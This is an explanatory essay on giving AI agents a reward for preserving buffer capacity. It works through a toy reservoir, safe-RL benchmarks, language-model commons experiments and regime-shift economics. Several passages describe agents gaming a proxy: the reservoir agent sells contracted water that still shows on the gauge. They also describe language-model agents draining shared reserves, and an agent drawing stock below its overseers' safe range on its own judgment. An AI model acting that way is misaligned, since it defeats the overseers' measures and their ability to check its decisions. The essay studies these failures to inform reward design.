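# Rewarding AI agents for preserving buffer capacity, not only for avoiding collapse

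## What is buffer capacity, and how can an agent be made to care about it?

Buffer capacity, or buffer for short, is how much a system can lose or absorb before it collapses. A household with six months' wages in savings can keep paying the rent after losing a salary, while one that spends all its pay each month can't, even though the two look the same in an ordinary month. An AI agent instructed only to keep a system from collapsing has no direct reason to preserve a buffer, and may use it all up without breaking its instruction. The alternative is to include the buffer in the agent's objective, so that the agent is rewarded for as long as the system keeps its reserves, spare parts and ability to recover.

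### Buffers, thresholds and margins

Buffers take three forms. Stored reserves are stocks that a system can draw on, like the household's savings. Redundant parts are spares that sit idle until something fails and then take over, like the spare tyre in a car. Recovery capacity is the ability to rebuild what a shock has taken away, as when a broken bone heals.

The collapse threshold is the level of the system's state below which it fails and cannot return, or returns only with great difficulty. The margin is the distance between the present state and that threshold. Lake Powell, the reservoir behind Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, has a threshold of 3,490 feet above sea level. At or below that level, according to KNAU's *Groups sound alarm on impending crisis at Glen Canyon Dam* (2025), the dam's turbines stop generating and water can leave only through tubes of limited capacity. The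 Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, projected a level of 3,538.47 feet for 1 January 2026, which is a margin of about 48 feet. When the lake later reached a record low, WaterWorld's *Lake Powell hits record low as Colorado River crisis deepens* put the margin at about 30 feet. Crossing this threshold would be difficult to reverse but not permanent, since a refilled lake could drive the turbines again. The unit used to measure the margin also matters, because a canyon widens towards the top and the highest foot of margin therefore holds more water than the lowest.

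Ecologists had made similar distinctions earlier. In *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems*, Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004) use "latitude" for how far a system can change before it loses the ability to recover, and "precariousness" for how close it is to that threshold. Latitude corresponds roughly to buffer capacity, and precariousness rises as the margin shrinks. They add "resistance", the difficulty of moving the system at all, and illustrate it with the human body. Normal body temperature is very near the point at which a person dies, yet people seldom reach that point because evolution has given them strong temperature regulation. A thin margin with good regulation can therefore be safer than a wide margin with none, so a measure of the margin alone will sometimes rank systems wrongly.

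This family of properties is usually called "resilience", a term with no agreed definition. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, collect five definitions from engineering alone. One includes preventing trouble, while another counts only safe and efficient recovery. Fischer, Memmen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Resilience Learning*, set learning agents to attack and defend a simulated power grid. They noted that the term lacks a coherent definition across fields, and instead used a curve of system performance with a failure threshold drawn across it.

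Some of the disagreement is about substance. Holling's (1996) *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* distinguishes two meanings of "resilience". Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to equilibrium after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime. The two measures can rank systems differently. For example, if two reservoirs both fail below 30 units, and one holds 90 units and gains 2 a week while the other holds 40 and gains 30 a week, the first can survive a sudden loss of 60 units and the second a loss of only 10. But the first needs five weeks to recover from a loss of 10 units, while the second needs less than a week. Anyone who wants to reward "resilience" has to decide which kind to reward. "Buffer capacity" covers both, but it leaves open how to weigh them against each other.

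### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take by receiving a numerical score, called a reward, after each one. The state is the part of the current situation that matters for what happens next, and it changes after each action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. Often it can observe only part of the state. For example, it may be able to read the water level behind a dam but not observe the dam's condition.

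The total usually gives later rewards less weight. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a worked case: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. At γ = 0 the agent looks no further than the present step. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the task has no end, and it also makes the agent hurry.

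The same formula describes an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance at every step of permanently entering a state without reward, which *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) calls a "death" state. With weekly steps and γ at 0.99, the agent plans as if there were a 1 per cent chance each week that everything ends, and so expects to last about 100 weeks. The agent can cause or prevent collapse, but its actions don't change the chance of this imaginary death.

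### A reservoir with an agent in charge

A small example can carry most of the argument. A reservoir has room for 100 units of water and starts full. Ten units flow in every week, and each week the agent decides how much to sell, at a reward of 1 per unit. The stock then changes by a simple rule:

next stock = stock + 10 − units sold, up to a maximum of 100

The state is the stock, and the action is the amount sold. If the stock falls below the threshold of 30, supply fails permanently and the agent earns nothing more. The margin starts at 70.

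The reservoir can have all three kinds of buffer. The water above 30 units is the stored reserve, a second pump would be a redundant part, and the inflow is the recovery capacity. If the stock dropped to 31 units, the reservoir would take seven weeks without sales to refill.

Sales of 10 units a week keep the stock steady at any level from 30 to 100. As long as nothing goes wrong, an agent that keeps the stock at 31 can therefore earn as much each week as one that keeps it at 90. At γ = 0.99 that income is worth 1,000 in total, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid collapse but no reason to stay far away from it.

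### Three objectives compared

Overseers, the people or institutions that set the agent's objective and check its results, could add protection to the sales reward in at least three ways.

- A collapse penalty takes away 1,000 in the week the stock falls below 30 and changes nothing in any other week.
- A floor is a fixed level below which the agent may not take the reserve. With a floor at 40, any sale that would leave less than 40 units is off limits.
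- A buffer term is a part of the reward that depends on how much buffer remains. A simple version pays 0.1 a week for each unit of stock above 30.

The table gives the reward for one week in which the agent sells 10 units and so leaves the stock where it was.

| Objective | Stock 90 | Stock 50 | Stock 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse penalty | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Floor at 40 | 10 | 10 | not allowed; the agent may sell 1 unit at most |
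| Buffer term | 16 | 12 | 10.1 |

The collapse penalty is the same for all three stocks, although a leak of two units would end supply at 31 and have little effect at 90. The agent values the 59 units between those two levels only as goods to sell, and because it discounts future rewards, it prefers to sell them soon. If the inflow varied from week to week, the chance of a penalty would make 31 less attractive than 50. The agent would then keep some margin, but only as much as its own forecast of dry weeks justified.

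The floor distinguishes 31 from the other levels, but it doesn't distinguish 90 from 50, so an agent that wants to sell will go down to 40 and stay there. The floor's protection also depends on the overseers choosing the right level. If supply actually failed below 45, an agent that always obeyed the floor would still destroy the reservoir.

Only the buffer term distinguishes all three stocks, and it does so long before anything fails. Its strength depends on the discount factor. If the agent sells one extra unit, it gains 1 immediately but loses 0.1 this week and every later week. At γ = 0.99 those lost rewards are worth 10, so the agent keeps the unit. At γ = 0.9 they are worth exactly 1, and below that the agent sells even with the buffer term. Overseers therefore have to take the agent's discount factor into account when they set the buffer reward. They do not strictly need to know the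 threshold, because rewarding the whole stock instead of the part above 30 adds a flat 3 a week before collapse and leaves the order of the three stocks unchanged. The reward could also take several shapes other than a straight line.

### Preserving a buffer and accumulating without limit

With the same numbers, this simple version makes the agent withhold too much water. If the agent takes charge of a reservoir that stands at 50, each unit it withholds is worth 10 in future buffer payments and only 1 in sales. It therefore sells nothing for five weeks, until the reservoir is full, and the customers go without water. Only the height of the dam limits how much the agent stores, so an agent that could raise the dam would have the same reason to do so.

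Preserving a buffer is a more limited aim. It means keeping enough to meet plausible shocks, drawing on it when they come, and rebuilding it afterwards. Water managers already do this. For Lake Powell, the Bureau of Reclamation (2025) set out to protect a target level of 3,525 feet and committed to considering every available tool to keep it from falling below 3,500. It planned to hold back 0.598 million acre-feet between December 2025 and April 2026, so that the lake would not run low before the spring, and to release the same amount later in the water year. The total released over the year did not have to change.

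Not every buffer is worth keeping. Walker and colleagues note that resilience is not always good, and one of their examples is a lake that has turned from clear to turbid, with frequent blooms of toxic algae. The turbid state can be very stable, which makes it harder for managers to restore clear water. A buffer term makes sense only for a system that the overseers want to keep roughly as it is.

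### Two doubts

A buffer term needs a number at every step, and we may not be able to supply a good enough one. A gauge can measure stored water, but not recovery capacity. If silt or a drier climate cut the inflow from 10 units a week to 5, the reservoir would lose half its recovery capacity while the gauge still showed 90. Paglioni and colleagues point out a more fundamental difficulty, which is that the ability to respond to a failure becomes visible only once something has failed. Output figures can also mislead. Holling describes semi-arid grasslands in east and south Africa where wild herds used to graze hard and then move on, which preserved deep-rooted, drought-resistant grasses. Ranchers replaced this pattern with steady, moderate grazing, and more productive but drought-sensitive grasses took over. The land yielded more in the short term, so an agent trained on yield would have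 learned to graze it the same way. But a drought that the old grassland would have survived could then turn the land into shrub.

The other doubt is whether the target would still protect the buffer once an agent tries hard to score well on it, because the score is only a proxy for the buffer. The reservoir agent, for example, could sell next month's water today under contract. The gauge would not move, so the agent would collect both the sale price and the buffer payment, even though the reserve already belonged to someone else. Overseers cannot fix this just by raising the payment. It has to be large enough to compete with sales, and a larger payment also gives the agent more to gain from water that still shows on the gauge but has already been sold.

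## Why does an agent that only avoids collapse use up the reserve?

Suppose the reservoir agent knows the exact collapse threshold, 30 units, and the overseers have set the floor at the same level. Starting from a full reservoir, the agent sells the whole reserve of 70 units in the first week, along with the ten units that flow in. After that it sells only the inflow, and the stock stays at 30 units as long as nothing goes wrong.

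The agent can sell at most the inflow plus those 70 units, regardless of timing. A unit sold t weeks from now adds γᵗ to the agent's total, so if the agent discounts at all, it does best by selling all 70 now. At γ = 0.99, selling all 70 immediately adds 70, while selling one extra unit a week for 70 weeks adds about 50. An agent that did not discount would earn the same average income at every stock level, so it would have no reason to keep the reserve either.

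The floor changes little here. Without it, the agent could also sell the last 30 units, but it would then lose all later income, which is worth 990 at γ = 0.99. It would still stop at 30 unless γ were below 0.75. The agent empties the buffer and avoids collapse because doing both earns it the most from sales.

### Why the best point lies on the limit

The reservoir is one case of a general rule about optimisation under a limit. Let R(x) be the total reward from settling at stock x, and let c be the lowest stock allowed. If R rises as x falls, an agent at any stock above c can earn more by moving slightly lower while staying within the limit, so the optimum is c. Economists call the gain from moving a limit by one unit its shadow price. When the reservoir's floor is above the real threshold, the floor's shadow price is 1, because lowering it by one unit lets the agent sell one more unit.

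The rule fails when the reserve produces income. Fish stocks are the usual example, since more fish produce more young until they run short of food. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) uses the same kind of growth for a simulated energy reserve. Replenishment peaks when the reserve is half full and falls to zero when it is nearly empty or completely full. A patient owner would keep such a stock far above collapse, because it yields most there. But the reservoir gains ten units a week however much it holds, and a spare pump produces nothing until the first pump breaks. The argument applies most strongly to buffers like these, which are useful only when something goes wrong.

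In a dry week, nothing flows in and the reservoir loses 5 units before the agent can act. If the stock was at 30, it drops to 25 and supply fails permanently. Nothing the agent does that week can prevent this, because it has already sold the reserve. A stock of 90 would drop only to 85, and the agent could even keep selling. A full reservoir could survive 14 such weeks in a row if the agent suspended sales.

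### Do trained agents use up what they are allowed?

Safe reinforcement learning offers a partial test. Researchers in this field often give an agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost to keep under a limit:

maximise the expected sum of rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this set-up on the simulated robot tasks from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019). A robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step in which it did something unsafe, such as entering a hazardous area or knocking a fragile vase. The limit d was 25 per 1,000-step episode. A robot that incurs a total cost of 10 leaves 15 unused, which corresponds to the margin.

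The training objective gives no reward for that margin. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements have a "saturation point", beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. That is reasonable for a robot whose allowance resets each episode, but much less so for a reservoir, where this week's withdrawals determine whether next week's shock causes collapse.

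One common training method, the Lagrangian method, also pushes costs up towards the limit. It subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ during training while the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. For an agent below the limit, the penalty per unit of cost therefore keeps shrinking until the cost reaches the limit or λ reaches zero.

Across 18 environments, Ray and colleagues found that the Lagrangian version of PPO, a standard training algorithm, earned 24 per cent of the reward of unconstrained PPO. Its average excess over the cost limit was 2.6 per cent of unconstrained PPO's. This measure counts any cost below the limit as zero excess, so it doesn't show how much of the allowance the agents left unused.

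A later benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), reports each agent's cost as a share of the cost limit. Over its 20 navigation tasks, the median works out at 5.2 times the limit for unconstrained PPO, 0.80 for Lagrangian PPO, and about 1.09 for the Lagrangian version of TRPO, another standard algorithm. The two Lagrangian medians are near the limit, but individual results vary widely, from zero to 2.56 times the limit for Lagrangian PPO. In the four tasks where its cost was zero, Lagrangian PPO earned at most 13 per cent of the unconstrained reward, which suggests that it had barely learned the task. But in three of six further tasks, which required robots to move fast without breaking a speed limit, its cost was less than a quarter of the cost limit and it still earned 44 to 54 per cent of the unconstrained reward. Agents trained this way tend to use the cost they are allowed, but imperfect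 training can leave them well below the limit or well above it.

Even an agent that respects the limit can occasionally cause a disaster. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) point out in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a limit on expected cost treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. With a limit of 25, an agent could behave perfectly in 39 episodes and unsafely at every step of the fortieth, and its average cost would still be exactly 25.

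A stricter limit, even one of zero, only moves the line that the agent approaches and still gives it no reason to stay clear of that line. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a limit of zero for the methods it compares, aiming for almost certain safety. However, *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reports that when the limit was 0 instead of 25, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward.

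### Language models that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) tested language models on a more direct version of the problem. In its simulation, GovSim, a group of agents must limit their use of a shared resource that regrows. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes groups of five agents, all running the same model, in three scenarios. In the original tests, only the largest and most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. Communication between the agents was key to success.

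*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of these failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of extraction. It also cites 2025 work in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved the resource better. The GovSim researchers had tried a similar remedy by telling each agent, in a prompt, how much everyone could take before the resource began to shrink.

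*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is a recent successor that varies how much slack the agents have. Five agents managed a fishery for 12 rounds. Each needed seven units of fish a round and could save any surplus. Fish left in the lake doubled, up to the lake's capacity. A run succeeded if it lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four families: Claude 4.5 (Haiku and Sonnet), GPT-5.4 (Mini and Nano), Qwen 3.5 (Flash and 122B) and Mistral (Small 4 and Large 3). Each model played five runs per condition, for a total of 40 runs per condition.

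| Condition | Success when agents could only talk | Success when agents could also pass laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ample fish | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Early surplus, later shortage, no slack overall | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Final harvest too small for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The middle row is the most relevant to buffers. The lake produced just enough over the whole game, but the agents had to store the early surplus to cover the later shortage. Only two of 40 runs succeeded. In the harshest condition, Rehm also gave some groups a starting treasury of 100 units, which they could share out by law. Success rose from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. A reserve clearly helps, but Rehm supplied this one, so the result doesn't show whether the agents would have built it up themselves.

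The energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues shows in more detail how a reserve runs out. In each run, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) acted as households with surplus solar power by day and demand by night. They shared a reserve that could hold 60 kWh and started at 30 kWh. Each agent had instructions to maintain its own supply and a warning that heavy use of the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone. The agents had no instruction to preserve the reserve, and they could not communicate. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know the number. Each model completed ten runs per condition.

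When the reserve could regrow as fast as the agents needed to draw on it, all three models kept it at or very near the level where it regrows fastest. When demand was 1.2 times the fastest regrowth rate, 29 of 30 runs ended a round with the reserve practically empty. The agents could have avoided this by switching off some flexible demand or sharing more of their daytime surplus. Instead they met their demand early, and 93 to 99 per cent of the energy they had to take from the outside grid came in the second half of the run. More reasoning effort helped Gemini a lot but made no significant difference to the other two models.

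The boundary argument predicts that a competent optimiser will stop at the threshold, but these groups did worse, drawing down the reserve that their own later supply depended on. Sharing is part of the explanation, since an agent that holds back makes the whole sacrifice and gets only part of the benefit. But sharing cannot explain all of it, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users of the same system would keep the reserve up at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.90, such users would drain it about as far as the language models did. The models therefore behaved as if they gave too little weight to the future, although the researchers note that limited planning, poor understanding of how the reserve regrows or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

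### When does optimisation lead to caution?

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) models a single decision-maker, which removes the problem of sharing. The model has a prosperous state and a degraded state. In the prosperous state, the agent can take a safe reward r_l, or try for a larger reward r_h and risk a collapse with probability δ. The agent gets no reward in the degraded state, and a careful agent recovers from it with probability ρ at each step.

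They compare a cautious policy, which always takes the safe reward, with a risky one that goes for the larger reward whenever the system is prosperous. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher discounted value. It is sustainable if every state it eventually visits has a value above some acceptable minimum, and safe if it ends up only in the prosperous state. Scaled so that a constant reward is worth exactly itself, the values of the two policies in the prosperous state are:

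cautious: r_l

risky: r_h × (1 − δ)(1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

Suppose the safe reward is half the larger one and ρ is 0.2. At γ = 0, the risky policy is optimal until the chance of collapse reaches 50 per cent per step. That limit falls to 19 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 15 per cent at γ = 0.99. The agent takes less risk as γ rises, but even without discounting it accepts up to about a one-in-seven chance of collapse at every step, because recovery takes about five steps on average. If recovery is impossible, the limit at γ = 0.99 drops to about 1 per cent.

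Barfuss and colleagues then vary all the parameters evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45 per cent of cases the three criteria agree, meaning that a policy meets either all of them or none. The most common disagreement is a risky policy that is optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. The 45 per cent is a share of possible models, not of real systems in which optimisation is harmless. For farmland, where they assume that collapse takes about 100 years and recovery about 300, the risky policy is very likely to be optimal. For the climate, the cautious policy is optimal if collapse would come within about 20 years, but the risky one tends to be optimal if it would take 50 or more. An optimiser can therefore be less careful when collapse is further away, even if recovery is almost impossible.

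### A planner that gets everything right

A good objection is that the reservoir agent sold its reserve because its model contained no dry weeks, and that an agent with a correct model would have kept some water without any extra reward. We can check this by giving every week an independent 1 per cent chance of being dry, with the same loss of 5 units, and letting the agent stop sales when that happens. We keep γ at 0.99 and assume that the agent loses only its later sales in a collapse.

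At a stock of 30, the first dry week ends sales permanently, and the expected value of future sales is about 498. At 35, the reservoir can survive one dry week and then rebuild, which raises the value to about 976. Five units of water that would have sold for 5 are worth nearly 480 as a reserve. Another five units let the reservoir survive two dry weeks in a row and add about 9. Five more would cover a third consecutive dry week but add only about 0.1, so the agent sells them. It settles at 40, keeping a buffer of 10 units without being told to.

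The published models support the objection. In the energy experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated a policy for a planner who counts the electricity service of all four households. The planner's objective doesn't reward the reserve itself, yet in every condition at γ = 0.95, the planner keeps the reserve above the level at which it regrows fastest. In the model by Barfuss and colleagues, a high enough chance of collapse makes caution optimal without any special reward for safety.

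A buffer term would only make such an agent worse, because the reward of 0.1 a week per unit would lead it to store 60 units more than it needs. Anyone who proposes a buffer term therefore has to explain what the agent gets wrong without one.

### Three errors that a buffer term can correct

At least three errors make an agent's buffer too small. The table shows each one for the reservoir with a 1 per cent chance of a dry week.

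| Error | Stock the agent keeps | Stock it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse cost too low: the agent counts only its lost sales, while failure also costs the town 100,000 | 40 | 45 |
| Horizon too short: γ is 0.85 instead of 0.99 | 30 | 40 |
| Shocks left out: the agent's model has no dry weeks | 30 | 40 |

A reservoir kept at 40 holds a third more water than one kept at 30, but its supply is much safer. At 30, a single dry week ends supply, which happens after 100 weeks on average, while at 40 it takes three dry weeks in a row, which happens about once in a million weeks.

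All three errors lead the agent to keep too little in reserve. A buffer term leads it to keep more, which moves it in the right direction even if the overseers don't know which error it is making. The opposite errors, such as overestimating the harm from collapse or planning for imaginary shocks, make the buffer too large, and a buffer term would then make it even larger.

The first two errors have more direct remedies. The overseers can raise the penalty if the collapse cost is too low, and raise γ if the horizon is too short. They may have to raise γ, because at γ = 0.85 a buffer payment of 0.1 a week is too small to stop the agent from selling.

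Shocks left out of the model are harder to deal with. The agent weights a penalty by the probability of collapse, so if it believes that probability is zero, a penalty of a million has no more effect than a penalty of one. A longer horizon doesn't help either, because the agent still forecasts no dry weeks. A buffer term works because it rewards the agent for keeping a reserve in ordinary weeks, whatever the agent forecasts. This is the best reason to use one, provided that the measured reserve is real and the threshold is where the overseers think it is. If the overseers can name a shock and estimate how often it happens, they should put it into the agent's model and let the agent work out the buffer. The buffer term is for shocks they can't list, so they have no forecast from which to calculate how large the term should be.

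## What changes when the threshold is unknown, or known better to the agent than to its overseers?

So far, everyone has known that the reservoir's supply fails below 30 units. Suppose instead that the overseers and the agent both believe the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 20 to 40 units. They can learn more only by lowering the stock and seeing whether supply fails.

Selling down to 40 is safe. If the lowest stock so far is m, somewhere below 40, and supply still works, the threshold must lie between 20 and m. Taking one more unit then causes collapse with probability

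1 / (m − 20)

Each unit sells for 1. The table assumes that collapse costs 15.

| Lowest stock so far | Chance that the next unit causes collapse | Expected loss from the next unit | Chance of having collapsed on the way down from 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5% | 0.75 | 0% |
| 38 | 5.6% | 0.83 | 10% |
| 36 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 20% |
| 35 | 6.7% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 30 | 10% | 1.50 | 50% |
| 25 | 20% | 3.00 | 75% |

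The agent gains by selling until the stock reaches 35, where the expected loss from selling another unit equals the price. It only has to look one step ahead, because each unit is riskier to sell than the one before. Each sale carries at most a 6.3 per cent risk of collapse, but the combined risk is one in four.

When a threshold's location is uncertain, the risk of crossing it rises gradually instead of jumping at a known point. In *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*, the economist Pannell (2012) compares this risk to a hill slope and advises against managing as if there were a cliff edge.

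The agent lowers the buffer to a level that depends on the cost of collapse. If the cost is below 20, it stops at 20 plus the cost. If the cost is 20 or more, it never goes below 40. At γ = 0.99, the lost sales alone are worth 990, so a patient agent would stay at 40. If it had known the threshold was at 30, it would have gone down to 30, so uncertainty adds 10 units to the buffer in this case.

### Large draws and shared reservoirs

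The stop at 35 assumes that the agent takes one unit at a time and sees the result before taking the next. If it could take 20 units at once, it would sell all 20 and come out 5 ahead, even though supply would certainly fail. Selling unit by unit down to 35 has an expected gain of only 0.75. A collapse penalty of 15 therefore restrains the agent only if it draws slowly. Overseers can prevent this by limiting how much the agent may sell before they check that supply still works.

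Sharing the reservoir also weakens restraint when the threshold is unknown. Suppose five agents take turns selling from it, and each would lose 3 in a collapse, a fifth of the total loss. They would respect a known threshold, because whoever crossed it would gain 1 and lose 3. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 20 to 40, the agent that takes the first unit below 40 has an expected loss of only 0.15. The agents therefore keep selling until the stock reaches 23, by which point there is an 85 per cent chance that supply has failed.

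### Learning by setting new lows

Lowering the stock is risky, but it also produces information. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, analyse this trade-off for a reserve that also rises and falls at random. A decision-maker extracts from the reserve and knows only how likely each possible threshold is. When the reserve reaches the threshold, the system changes irreversibly and the decision-maker is left with a less productive one. The aim is to maximise the expected value of

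discounted extraction before the change + discounted value of the less productive system

The best decision depends on two numbers, the present reserve and the lowest reserve yet reached. Suppose the gauges on two reservoirs both read 60 units, but one reservoir has fallen to 32 without failing and the other has never been below 45. The first can release 28 units without risking collapse, because its threshold cannot be above 32, while the second can safely release only 15.

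The agent learns nothing more about the threshold while the first reservoir stays above 32, its previous low. Every level that could still be the threshold is below that, so a working supply of 50 or 35 rules nothing out. Only a new low can rule out more levels, and it also risks collapse. Someone who starts at 40 has to accept a 50 per cent chance of collapse to find out whether 30 is safe.

When the reserve stands at its lowest level so far, the solution has three cases:

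- The decision-maker lets the reserve grow and extracts only what rises above an upper limit. This limit depends on the lowest level yet reached.
- The decision-maker immediately extracts a lump sum, which brings the reserve down to a calculated level, and then follows the first policy.
- No optimal policy exists. The decision-maker would like to go straight down to the calculated level, but only if the threshold is not on the way.

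After a collapse, the decision-maker would again keep a reserve in the less productive system and extract the rest. The size of that reserve determines whether the second or third case applies. If it is no larger than the calculated level, a lump-sum extraction that crosses the threshold does no extra harm, because the decision-maker would have extracted the same water anyway. If the reserve is larger, a lump sum may remove water that should have stayed, so the decision-maker does best to extract very quickly but not all at once, which lets it stop the moment the system changes. No policy reaches the best possible value in this case, because faster extraction gets closer to it but a single jump risks overshooting.

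Large draws worked better in the reservoir example because water left behind after a collapse was worth nothing to the agent. Décamps and colleagues assume that a unit left in the less productive system is worth at least as much as a unit extracted. Under that assumption, there is no advantage in taking more than the threshold allows.

In the first case, the upper limit falls whenever the level reaches a new low. If a drought sets a new low and nothing fails, the best policy from then on is to keep less in reserve. This is sound if the threshold never moves and every collapse is immediately visible. But if silt builds up around the intake, the threshold may rise, and a low that was safe ten years ago may no longer be safe. Décamps and colleagues also cite models in which the crossing itself is invisible and the catastrophe follows later. In that case, an agent at 35 whose supply still works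 might have already crossed a threshold at 38.

### When does the risk of collapse make the best policy more cautious?

Resource economists have found that a risk of collapse favours a larger reserve only in some cases, depending on what the collapse destroys and whether a larger reserve makes it less likely. *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) analyses this for a renewable resource such as a fishery. A regime shift, which is a lasting change in how a system behaves, either wipes out the stock or makes it grow more slowly. The probability of the shift either depends on the size of the stock or is fixed independently of it.

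Without any risk, the owner keeps the stock at the level s where G′(s) = r. Here r is the discount rate and G′(s) is the extra growth from one more unit of stock. Extra growth shrinks as the stock gets larger, so a higher required G′ means a smaller stock. If a shift would wipe out the stock, the condition becomes

G′(s) = r + λ(s) + λ′(s) × V(s) / p

where λ(s) is the yearly risk of a shift, λ′(s) is how that risk changes with the stock, V(s) is the value of the resource before the shift and p is the price of a unit. The term λ(s) works like a higher discount rate, because there is less reason to preserve a stock that may disappear anyway. The last term is negative when a larger stock is safer, and it favours keeping more. Polasky and colleagues trace these two opposing effects to William Reed's work on forests and fisheries in the 1980s. The overall result can go either way.

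If the shift only slows growth, the owner can still sell the remaining stock afterwards, and λ(s) drops out:

G′(s) = r + λ′(s) × (V₁(s) − V₂(s)) / p

V₁ and V₂ are the values before and after the shift. A larger stock is now clearly better if it reduces the risk; otherwise, the risk makes no difference. The table applies both conditions to Polasky and colleagues' illustrative growth curves, with a discount rate of 5 per cent, and gives the best stock as a share of the resource's original capacity. In the last column, the shift cuts that capacity by a quarter.

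| Yearly risk of a shift | Shift wipes out the stock | Shift slows growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 10% at every stock | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Falls from 10% when empty to 8% when full | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| Falls from 20% when empty to zero when full | 62.5% | 51.2% |

If an agent expects total collapse no matter what it does, it has a reason to spend the reserve sooner. If the reservoir's dam had an additional 1 per cent chance each week of failing for reasons unrelated to the water level, the agent would plan as if γ were about 0.98 instead of 0.99. A warning of disaster can therefore lead the agent to shrink the buffer, unless it also believes that a larger buffer makes the disaster less likely.

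The effect of a threshold also depends on other assumptions. *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control* (De Zeeuw and Zemel) finds that a possible sudden jump in pollution damage leads to cautious behaviour. But the literature review in *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2026) reports that the best harvest can become more aggressive if the planner doesn't much mind large year-to-year swings in the harvest. It also describes a 2023 model in which a planner's bias towards the present cancels out the caution that a threshold would otherwise cause.

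To's own model has no randomness and a fixed tipping point, below which the resource grows more slowly. The best long-run stock can lie exactly at that point, much as the reservoir agent settles on its limit. If growth recovers as soon as the stock returns to the tipping point, a small disturbance causes a large but temporary loss. If the resource has hysteresis, it recovers only at a higher stock than the one at which it failed, so the same disturbance leads to a long period of slow growth or to a state from which recovery is no longer worthwhile. To compares this with the cod fishery of the north-west Atlantic, which collapsed in the early 1990s. The cod recovered modestly between 2005 and 2016 and have since levelled off.

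### An agent that knows more than its overseers

Now suppose the agent has studied the reservoir and places the threshold between 22 and 26 units, while the overseers still believe it lies between 20 and 40. The agent sells down to 26 and stops, because selling the next unit would carry a 25 per cent risk of crossing the threshold. The overseers see the stock fall 14 units into the range they consider dangerous, and they don't know why.

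The agent may be right, and better information is a good reason to keep a smaller buffer. As calculated earlier, a 1 per cent weekly chance of a dry week justifies keeping 10 units above the threshold. The overseers would need to keep 50 units to have that protection wherever the threshold lies, but someone who knew that it was at most 26 would need only 36. The agent's knowledge therefore justifies releasing 14 units. It doesn't justify releasing another 10 to reach 26, where a single dry week would lower the stock to 21 and end supply. The agent released those 10 because it left dry weeks out of its model, and the overseers could easily mistake that error for the benefit of better information.

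Success also does not prove that the agent knew the threshold. The overseers estimate that an agent that knew nothing about it and sold down to 26 anyway would avoid collapse 30 per cent of the time. If they initially thought the agent was equally likely to be well informed or reckless, continued supply at 26 would raise the probability that it was well informed to only 77 per cent. They also get this evidence too late to save the 14 units.

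Shared errors are harder to detect. The agent and the overseers may rely on the same records and the same kinds of model, and their agreement is then weak evidence that either is right. Boettiger, Mangel and Munch (2014), in *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming*, show how such an error can arise. They simulated a fish population with a tipping point and fitted three models to 40 periods of data, including the model that had generated the data. Three standard criteria for choosing between models all ranked the true model last, and two ranked a model with no tipping point first. The models looked alike at the stock levels in the data, and the simplest model had the advantage of fewer parameters. Harvesting according to that model drove the simulated population to extinction.

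Boettiger and colleagues tested the standard methods on an easy case, with a single species and the true model among the candidates. Their alternative, a Gaussian process, is a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the observed data. Harvest policies based on it did almost as well as policies based on the true model. For the reservoir, this suggests checking which stock levels the agent's evidence comes from. If all its records come from weeks when the stock was above 45, its narrow range of 22 to 26 depends mainly on the model it chose.

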